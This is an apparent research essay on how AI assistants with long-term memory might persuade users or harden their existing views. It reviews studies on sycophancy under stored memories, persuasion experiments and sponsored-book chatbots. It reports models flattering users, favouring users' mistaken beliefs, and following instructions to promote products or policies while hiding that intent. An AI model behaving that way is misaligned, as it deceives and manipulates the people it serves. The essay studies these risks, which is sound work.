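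The answer depends heavily on how often contacts happen. In the table, the weekly and daily values of *q* assume that the effect fades at a constant rate, leaving 40% after 30 days. The value for ten months comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which an AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, when researchers asked people again five to ten months later.

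| Time between contacts | Share that survives (q) | Limit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 0.15 | 0.51 pp |
| One month | 0.40 | 0.72 pp |
| One week | 0.81 | 2.2 pp |
| One day | 0.97 | 14 pp |

The last row applies the formula to an extreme case and is not a forecast. It assumes that the nurse would put up with an argument about the minimum wage every day and that the hundredth argument would move her as much as the first. More likely, the assistant would use its best points early, and she would get tired of the subject or find counterarguments. Opinions may also revert fastest in the first few days, in which case less than 81% of the effect would remain after a week.

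However, some of the effect may last longer than the formula predicts. If 60% of it disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet about 15% remained in the longer follow-up. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fading slows over time. If so, the effect of monthly contacts could build up to more than 0.72 pp.

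The gain from each contact, *e*, could also grow as the record gets longer. If a long record tripled *e* to 1.29 pp, as in one of the previous section's illustrations, the limit for monthly contacts would be 2.15 pp.

Repeated conversations could make an assistant much more persuasive even if its memory added little. By the same formula, the average conversation's effect on opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 9.4 pp, would build up to about 15.7 pp with monthly contacts. The gain from personalization would grow in proportion, so it would still be about a twentieth of the total.

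No study has shown that persuasion effects add up in this way. The closest is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each debated one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how much it had changed their views.

The dataset doesn't compare models with and without memory, and it can't easily show whether the changes in participants' views accumulated. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments but didn't give them a position to argue for. The ratings also record how much a participant's view changed but not in which direction, so someone who reported some change every week could have moved steadily one way or ended up where they started.

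## How memory can strengthen views the user already holds

An assistant that keeps agreeing with a user may make her more certain of her opinion without changing it. Most persuasion experiments would miss this kind of **reinforcement** because they measure how far people move toward a position the researchers chose.

Suppose two people rate their agreement with a statement at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each then talks to an assistant that backs their own side. Afterward they are at 25 and 75. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50, but their average is still 50, so persuasion measured as a change in the average is zero. Researchers could detect the shift by measuring extremity, the distance from the midpoint of the scale, which has risen from 20 to 25 for both. They would also have to ask about certainty, because someone could stay at 30 but feel more certain.

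Memory could strengthen users' existing views through sycophancy if stored records make a model agree with users more and that agreement makes them more certain. Researchers have tested both effects, but in separate experiments.

### Agreement and mirroring after two weeks of use

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at US colleges. Each student asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and looked for agreement, which here means telling users that they did nothing wrong, and mirroring, which means explaining an issue from the user's viewpoint.

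One study tested how often models agree with the user by having five models answer ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a quarrel. The readers had blamed the original poster in all ten cases. In one, the user takes a free hotel room during a 17-hour layover and leaves a friend without a visa at the airport. Most of the requests ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The study used GPT-4o to classify the replies, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

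The models answered each request without any context and with three kinds of context:

- unrelated chats of about the same length, which contained nothing about the user
- the user's own two weeks of conversation
- a memory profile, a summary of up to 20 sentences about the user's personality

The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

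| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Own conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |

With a memory profile, Gemini's share of sycophantic replies rose from 30% to about 75%. The paper's summary gives this change, the largest, as "+45%", meaning percentage points. Strictly, 45 points is the estimate for participants who were neither men nor liberals, and the paper's other coefficients imply an average of about 42 points for the whole group.

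Knowledge of the user may not explain these increases. Three of the models also became more agreeable after reading chats that had nothing to do with the user. The memory profile contained less information than the full conversation, yet it had a much larger effect on three models. The profile came with an instruction to respond in line with the user's personality, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information. For the two models they checked, agreement didn't rise with how accurately the model could describe the user's personality.

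The ten requests are also a rough test of sycophancy. The researchers shortened the Reddit posts and turned romantic partners into friends, so the readers' verdicts may not apply to the new versions. In one request, someone who works full-time wants a friend's guests to leave before 7 p.m., and a model that finds nothing wrong with that may be right rather than sycophantic.

In the test of mirroring, two models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as healthcare and immigration, with and without a student's conversation in the input. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their political views. Including the conversation made no significant difference on average. But when the model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the match was 0.41 points closer for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than when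 it couldn't infer them at all.

It makes sense that mirroring, unlike agreement, depends on knowing the user's views. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks "Was I wrong?" has shown the model which answer would please them, so it can flatter them even if they are a stranger. A request to explain a healthcare policy gives no such hint, so the model can answer from the user's viewpoint only if it already knows that viewpoint. A student who has asked only about statistics and recipes hasn't revealed it.

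Generous raters could account for part of the link, since they might approve of both the model's description of their politics and its explanations. But generosity alone wouldn't explain why students whose views the model described more accurately also tended to raise their ratings more between the explanation without context and the one with it.

### Memories that keep the claim and lose the correction

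In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested three commercial systems that turn conversations into memories (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). They took 598 science, medicine and morality questions with accepted answers. For each, they had language models write a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief that pointed to a wrong answer. A model then answered the question with that conversation in its input, with the memories extracted from it, or with neither. Of the questions the model answered correctly without any history, the sycophancy rate is the share on which it switched to the user's wrong answer.

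The paper reports a 25-fold increase in sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% with the full earlier conversation to 40.2% with the short notes that Mem0 had made from it. Because the model had some record of the conversation in both cases, the increase doesn't measure the effect of having memory versus having none.

The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the effect depends on the subject.

| What the model had | Science and medicine | Morality |
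|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On science and medicine questions, the memory systems added only about two wrong answers per hundred. The moral results are much worse but harder to interpret. Each moral question offered two options, and the user had expressed a norm that could justify the bad one. The model may have treated a note about that norm as a sign that the user wanted an answer based on their own values. Such an answer is still sycophantic by the paper's definition, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer identify what most people consider right.

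Bensal and colleagues think the main problem is that the software saves what the user claimed and drops the assistant's correction. Their other tests support this. On the moral questions, Mem0's sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

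Memories of users' correct beliefs also changed models' answers, leading them to the right answer 72–87% of the time on moral questions they had first answered wrongly. The memory systems thus made models follow the user whether the user was right or wrong. The problem was smaller when the systems included the assistant's replies when extracting memories, or stored a summary of the whole conversation.

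### Test cases built to make models fail

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates of sycophancy, but it uses test cases chosen to cause it. Each case pairs a list of memories with a neutral request. In one, the user is the president of a motorcycle club who believes that special motorcycle oil is a marketing gimmick. He asks for a section on oil changes for new members, and a model recommends ordinary car oil for every bike, which can make the clutch slip.

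The researchers built the 200 sycophancy cases in several steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote memories and a request. Its instructions called for memories that were "highly opinionated, biased, or incorrect" and a request that gave no hint of the bias.
2. Software made many variations of each case and favored the ones that drew the most sycophantic replies from three test models.
3. The researchers tried the best cases on a second set of models and kept those that still worked.
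4. Another model added harmless memories, such as a hobby or a pet, and people removed cases that seemed unnatural.

A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. In the headline results, a case counts as failed if any of three replies failed, which raises the failure rates. The table gives both versions of the rate for seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Single reply failed | At least one of three failed |
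|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 100% |

Half of the 18 models failed on about 98% or more of cases by the stricter count. The memories caused most of these failures. When the researchers removed the memories, the average failure rate for five models fell to about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the judge could still see the user's beliefs and may have counted coincidental overlap with them as agreement.

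Pulipaka and colleagues built their sycophancy cases by searching for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail and discarding the rest. Their 98% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary conversations, and their claim that the cases approximate the risk in real use is hard to accept. Real memories also seem to contain fewer strong opinions than these cases, since few of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied recorded a belief.

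When software filtered out memories that didn't closely match the request, the average sycophancy rate fell from 88% to 14%. But the failure rate on a separate set of tasks that needed the user's memories rose from 20% to 97%.

### A neutral question about a medicine

Suppose the nurse tells her assistant in February that she doesn't trust statins, the common cholesterol drugs, because a friend had muscle pain on them. The assistant replies that large trials have found clear benefits for people at high risk of heart disease. The memory software saves only one note: "User thinks statins do more harm than good." In August, after a blood test, she asks, "What should I know about statins?"

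Her question is neutral, but the note is now in the model's input and the assistant's earlier correction isn't. On PersistBench's scale, the possible replies might look like this:

| Score | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the benefits and side effects according to the medical evidence |
| 2 | Does the same, but calls her view of statins "a valid point" |
| 3 | Presents "statins help" and "statins do more harm than good" as equally reasonable views |
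| 4 | Takes her view as the answer and covers only side effects and alternatives |
| 5 | Makes up evidence that statins are dangerous |

The assistant could also use the note well by beginning with muscle pain, since that is what worries her, and explaining how often statins really cause it. Under the scale, a model may adapt its style to the user as long as it doesn't change the facts.

The two benchmarks give very different impressions of how likely a bad reply is. GPT-5.2 rarely changed a correct answer on science or medicine because of a memory, while the models in PersistBench failed on 89% of health cases on average. Part of the difference comes from PersistBench's search for failures. The form of the question probably matters too, because a model can answer the nurse's open question misleadingly without saying anything false, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right answer.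 A list of real side effects would score a 4 if it left out the benefits, and she might well take it for neutral information.

### What agreeable replies do to people

None of these three studies measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. Experiments on sycophantic chatbots without memory did, and they found that a chatbot's agreement can make people more certain of their views.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with a total of 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The increase came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If the same is true of medical advice, a list of side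 effects would harden the nurse's view of statins more than praise for her caution would.

Agreement can also affect what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a non-sycophantic one. The non-sycophantic model may have caused some of this difference by making people doubt that they were right.

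The researchers in these experiments made their chatbots sycophantic on purpose, so the results don't give the effect of memory. A rough estimate multiplies two numbers:

effect of memory = increase in the share of sycophantic replies × effect of one sycophantic reply

Suppose a sycophantic reply makes people 5 points more certain than an ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 100 (an invented figure). A memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of sycophantic replies by about 42 percentage points, so memory would add 0.42 × 5 = 2.1 points of certainty on average. For GPT-5.1, the estimated rise was 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and memory would add 0.15 points. The result therefore depends heavily on the model, and on whether a mildly agreeable reply affects people as much as one from a chatbot designed to agree.

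Reinforcement could be far stronger in rare cases. Jain and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a man who talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced he had discovered a new mathematical formula. One case can't show how much of his belief came from the chatbot, or whether stored memories contributed to it.

### Whether agreement helps a persuader

Months of agreement might build trust that a persuader could use later. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased. If the nurse's assistant has agreed with her about statins and her quarrel with her brother, she might accept its recommendation of a savings account.

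Agreement doesn't always build trust, though. Jain and colleagues mention an experiment by Sun and Wang, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), in which agreeable behavior increased trust when the model was less friendly. But a model that was already complimentary lost trust when it also changed its position to match the user's. Most commercial assistants are quite friendly, so constant agreement might make them seem insincere.

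An assistant that defers to its users may also be a poor tool for changing their minds. If it leaves out the benefits of statins because of what it remembers, it can't persuade the nurse to take one. A company could instruct it to argue for statins anyway, but she might then trust it less, because people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. No experiment has had an assistant agree with people for weeks and then argue against something they believe.

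The two possibilities may apply to different topics. Trust built through agreement would help a persuader most where the user has no firm opinion, as with the savings account, because the assistant wouldn't have to contradict her. Deference would hinder a persuader mainly where the record contains a strong belief that the persuader wants to change.

Some persuaders only need to strengthen or preserve views people already hold. A political campaign may want its supporters to become certain enough to vote, and a company selling an alternative to statins would benefit if a nurse who already distrusts statins continued to do so. A record of what people already believe is directly useful for these purposes, and the experiments on agreeable chatbots are more relevant to them than those that measure how far people move toward an assigned position.

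## Why the experiments could overstate the risk

Months of stored conversation might add less influence than the possibilities described so far suggest. AI models already change people's minds without knowing anything about them, and people sometimes react badly to a message that is obviously about them. Researchers also pay participants to listen to the model and instruct it to persuade them, and both conditions are unusual in everyday use.

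### Persuasion between strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their support for a British policy, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

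The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the AI wrote 55 words and took 92 seconds, the difference between them was 0.0 points (95% interval: −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

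Facts also persuaded people when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, mostly by explaining what a donation achieves.

These results suggest that general arguments account for most of the persuasion. A rough comparison shows how little a short profile adds. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with 4.2 percentage points more persuasion. If equal proportional increases in claims add equal amounts of persuasion, adding four or five claims to the 37 would increase persuasion by as much as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalization. However, the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the number of claims may not explain the whole 4.2 points.

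The human persuaders' accounts of their methods support the same conclusion. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. A long record could help a persuader use stories and values, but these persuaders had to guess at the values of people they had just met.

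*Personalized to Persuade* describes research on voters by Lin and colleagues that shows how misleading results can be without a generic version of the AI for comparison. In three experiments, a chatbot personalized its answers to participants' political preferences, and personalization looked like its most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received answers without personalization and found no significant difference in persuasion.

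But a detailed record could still make an AI more persuasive, even if generic messages already have a strong effect. The experiments with debaters never compared an AI that had a participant's record with one that didn't. The researchers also point out that the persuaders and participants were strangers, and messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

A large number of claims may also make up for not knowing the person. One of the researchers' possible explanations is that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that persuades them. Suppose that one argument in ten would work on the nurse. If an assistant picks *n* arguments at random, the chance that at least one of them works is:

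1 − 0.9ⁿ

Suppose each argument has an independent 10% chance of persuading a user. The chance that at least one works is then 98% for 37 arguments, 72% for 12 and 10% for one. If the assistant's record of the user showed which argument would work, it would add almost nothing in a long conversation but a great deal in a one-line reply. People who ask an assistant a quick question, or use it by voice, won't sit through 37 claims. The experiments in which persuasion without personalization had the largest effects may therefore be the ones in which a record is least useful.

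### When tailoring puts people off

Using personal details can make an assistant less persuasive. For *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

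All four versions of the assistant used the same prewritten arguments. One was neutral and untailored, one tied its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, one had a warm manner, with praise and emojis, and one combined tailoring and warmth. The neutral, untailored version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective, and so did warmth alone. The combined version was 3.6 points less effective than the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

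Tailoring changed how confident people said they were in the experts, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after talking to the assistant.

The tailoring was also conspicuous. The researchers had told these participants that the assistant would use their background, and it would announce, "Let me explain it based on your background in" nursing, for example. The nurse might then have read a comparison between flood barriers and hospital triage. That could make the subject more familiar, but it gives her no reason to reject the budget, whereas a conversation history could supply reasons that matter to her. The references to participants' backgrounds also made replies about 21 words longer. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth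 were no longer significant.

Tailoring can also fail because it fits the wrong person. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, ran two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the other half. Of the six posts:

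- two were generic
- two suited the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity
- two suited someone very different, so that an older, religious, conservative man might see a post for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman

In the first experiment, posts for the wrong person reduced donations, and posts for the right person did no better than generic ones. The second experiment found the reverse. Donations after posts for the right person averaged 13.7% of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than after generic posts (11.1%), while posts for the wrong person did about as well as generic ones (11.0%). Readers still rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94).

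Errors in stored memories, such as listing a debt the nurse has since paid off, could cause similar reactions, but a real record would rarely be wrong about everything.

An assistant could avoid some of these reactions by using what it knows without mentioning it. If it opened with a story because the nurse's record shows that stories persuade her, she would have no version written for someone else to compare it with. Participants in Caffier and colleagues' study likewise didn't know that any of the posts were tailored.

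Hidden tailoring doesn't always make an AI more persuasive, though. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 was no more persuasive when it used personal facts without mentioning them, and people were more reluctant on the first day with the DeepMind chatbots that had similar instructions. No experiment has yet shown that hidden tailoring works better than open tailoring.

### A chatbot that sells books

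Laboratory conversations are also unusual because the model is told to persuade and the participants are recruited. Few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot without being paid. If one person in ten did, and their opinions moved by 13 points, the average effect across everyone would be 1.3 points. Any added persuasion from a stored record would also be a tenth as large when averaged across everyone.

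These conditions could arise in shopping without a researcher creating them. A company has a reason to tell its chatbot to promote certain products, and customers are attentive because they want something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used ordinary search, and others used a chatbot running on one of five AI models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

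Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and if so, which. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
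| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's instructions mattered far more than the chat format. The chatbot did not sell significantly more sponsored books than ordinary search unless it was instructed to promote them, in which case it beat search by 39 points. It did this partly by talking down other books, either adding warnings to their descriptions or giving them only a flat sentence or two. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this happened.

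Hiding the intent cut the chatbot's advantage over search by about half, to 18 points. The models' pitches became less one-sided and less personalized. Personalization was 65 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books in the open version, but only 33 points more common in the hidden version. So a persuader that wants to stay unnoticed may not be able to use everything it knows about a person.

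The chatbots had no long-term memory, and each participant used one only once. This suggests that a seller can redirect people's choices without a stored record, and that deleting such records wouldn't prevent it. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser with access to a record could promote the book each person was most likely to accept. Salvi and colleagues think this could produce an even stronger effect.

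The participants also had little at stake. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book they had chosen, about two-thirds took the money. Few of them can have had a strong preference for the chatbot to overcome, and the chatbot might have much less influence on someone choosing a mortgage. The experiment still partly answers the objection about instructions, because it shows that a plausible commercial instruction can greatly affect what people choose.

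### Telling people about the instructions

Participants in persuasion experiments may also be less on guard than if they knew the AI's purpose. The most effective prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' study included an instruction not to reveal that the model was trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used that prompt in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about the chatbot.

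| What participants saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 pp |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 pp |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 pp |

The label made no real difference, probably because people already knew what it told them: 98–99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The third group also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal. These participants argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

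Disclosure might reduce persuasion even more in real life. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have left the conversation after reading the card. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so the 12.6 points overstate the effect on an average issue.

The warning in the book experiment worked less well. It reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points (with a rough 95% interval from a drop of 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point). Halving the chatbot's lead over search would have required a drop of about 19 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the sponsored books but didn't help people recognize the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The nurse might see "Sponsored" beside one novel and still not realize why the chatbot called another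 one slow.

The effect of disclosure might also wear off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such a notice, and someone who uses an assistant every day could see it hundreds of times. The notice also works only if the company describes the instructions truthfully. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but that kind of disclosure made no difference in this experiment.

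### Advertising in ChatGPT

A company can use a stored record to choose an advertisement without letting the advertiser influence what the assistant says. OpenAI says it maintains this separation in ChatGPT. It began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August 11 it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads are labeled and appear below replies on the free plan and a cheaper paid plan called Go.

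OpenAI may use memories and past chats to choose these ads if the user has turned on both memory and personalized ads, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can turn off personalization, or only the use of past chats and memory. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that ads for people who decline personalization depend on the current topic and a few other details, such as general location and device type. Personalized ads were not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first.

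Advertisers don't see any of this information about individual users. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* tells advertisers that they can supply "context hints", which describe the kinds of conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's software then matches ads to conversations, and advertisers get only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an ad.

Suppose the nurse asks ChatGPT for a week of cheap dinners, and its memory contains a note that she cooks for her mother. The table shows how OpenAI's rules apply to the ad and the reply.

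| | The ad | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Can it draw on memories and past chats? | Yes, with memory and personalized ads on | Yes, with memory on |
| Can advertisers influence it? | Yes, through bids, targeting choices and context hints | No |
| Is there a link between the two? | The conversation, including personalized replies, can help choose the ad | The model can't see the ad unless she shares it |

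So her record might help a meal-kit company reach her and might separately help ChatGPT suggest dinners her mother can eat. Under these rules, the company can't make ChatGPT recommend its kits or suggest that cooking from scratch is too much work for her.

The book experiment suggests that this separation matters a lot. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it argued for them. ChatGPT's ads are further from the reply than those listings were. They could still be more effective than the listings, because OpenAI can match ads to the user, while the researchers chose which books to sponsor at random. A record could also show when someone is most likely to buy, such as the week the nurse starts looking for a carer.

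OpenAI also doesn't accept political ads in ChatGPT, and it says it doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. If the company follows these rules, political campaigns can't use ChatGPT's ads to target people based on the memories ChatGPT has stored about them.

All of these are OpenAI's statements about its own systems, and outsiders would need access to check them. They also cover only ads in ChatGPT. Microsoft uses Copilot conversations to help choose ads under its own settings. A shop that builds an assistant on a commercial model writes its own instructions and could use them to make the model favor certain products.

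Even if a company's terms forbid such uses, they may not prevent them in practice, because the models in these experiments followed the researchers' instructions. In the book experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, promoted sponsored books when told to, and the promotion was harder to detect when they were told to hide it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an OpenAI model argued for policies under instructions to conceal its goal.

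### Incentives to use the record

An assistant with a useful record of a user poses little risk of directed persuasion until someone tells it to persuade. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen, who studies AI policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that companies will have strong reasons to use what they store, because the cost of computing power will push them to find new sources of income. She warns that they could use the data to sell sponsored products, promote political views or keep people using the assistant for longer.

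Her argument relies mainly on what happened with social media, and AI companies could act differently. She herself points out that memory also makes money more simply, by keeping customers. Language models are fairly interchangeable, but users have a reason not to switch to a competitor if their assistant has stored a lot about them. A company could earn enough from this without steering anyone, and steering could drive users away if they found out.

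The experiments provide some evidence of such a backlash, but it was mild. After the researchers told people in the book experiment which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books and by about 1 point in the search group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions supported somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. A backlash also requires people to notice the bias, and only about 15% of those who used the chatbot with hidden intent reported any.

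Experiments in which every model is told to persuade probably overstate how much stored records influence people today. But that instruction doesn't make them overstate how much the records could help a company persuade people. A record of a user's worries and decisions takes months to build up, but once it exists, the company could use a single update to instruct the assistant to persuade with it.

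## Studies that could measure the effect

None of the experiments described so far compared a persuasive assistant given months of someone's real conversations with the same assistant given a short profile. The three designs proposed below are meant to fill that gap, and they borrow heavily from existing studies. The first tests what a long record adds in a single conversation. The second separates the effect of the record from the effect of the user's relationship with the assistant, and the third tests memory over months of ordinary use.

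### A trial with donated chat histories

In the main design, everyone first donates a copy of their own chat history and rates their agreement with a policy. Researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four groups. In every group the same model argues for the same side, but it has different information:

- nothing about the participant
- a short profile
- the participant's own history
- another participant's history

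All four groups need to consist of donors. If only some did, the groups would differ in the kind of people they contained as well as in the information the model had. A smaller fifth group would chat with the model about something unrelated, just as the control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted about travel. This group is needed to calculate the persuasion effect, but not to compare the other four.

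Suppose the trial gave the same invented results as the nurse's minimum-wage study, with one group added:

| What the model had | Average agreement afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 |
| Short profile | 58.5 |
| Own history | 61 |
| Another person's history | 57 |

Three subtractions separate the possible causes:

- Own history − short profile = 2.5 pp. This answers the central question of how much a long record adds to what most experiments have tested.
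- Own history − another person's history = 4 pp. Both models had the same kind of text, so the difference comes from whether it was about the right person.
- Another person's history − nothing = −1 pp. This is the effect of supplying any history at all, including the harm done by details that don't fit.

The total personalization gain from the history is 61 − 58 = 3 pp, the sum of the last two results. A study with only the last two groups in the table would give an estimate of 4 pp, overstating the gain by a third, because the wrong history made the model less persuasive than no history did.

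The closest precedent is the experiment by Caffier and colleagues, who compared generic donation appeals with appeals written for the reader's own profile and for a wrong one. They created the wrong profile by reversing the reader's traits, which produces a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen stranger usually would. Researchers could also use the history of someone whose short profile is nearly the same as the participant's. The nurse's model would then get the history of another health worker in her early forties who also scored the minimum wage at about 45. Any advantage of the nurse's own history would have to come from information that isn't in her short profile. Finding such close matches would take a large pool of people willing to donate their histories.

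The model's instructions should be the same in every group. In the DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues couldn't rule out that different instructions caused participants' reluctance to take advice on the first day. In an extra group, the model could be told to personalize but given no information about the user, which would measure the effect of the instructions alone.

If the model wrote longer replies when it had a history, researchers could also mistake the effect of length for the effect of knowledge about the user. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting an AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, far more than a short profile has ever added. Researchers could cap reply length in all groups, or randomly assign half of each group to short replies and half to long ones. The second option would also test the idea that a history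 helps most when the assistant has room for only one argument.

A history may also lack something that the short profile contains. For example, the nurse's profile may include her opinion on the minimum wage, which she has never mentioned to her assistant. A model given her own history could then be no more persuasive than one given the profile, even if the history held a lot of other useful information. Researchers could measure what the history adds to the profile by including a group whose model has both.

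Donated chat histories will vary a lot in length. Participants in *Promptile* (2026), a study of how people reuse their prompts, exported their chat histories, and the researchers kept about a month of each. These averaged 192 prompts but ranged from 41 to 594. Comparing people with long and short histories could be misleading, because heavy users probably differ from light users in other ways, such as how much they trust AI. A better test would randomly give the model the last week, month or six months of each person's history. If the model were no more persuasive with six months than with a week, most of the stored record would add nothing to the effect.

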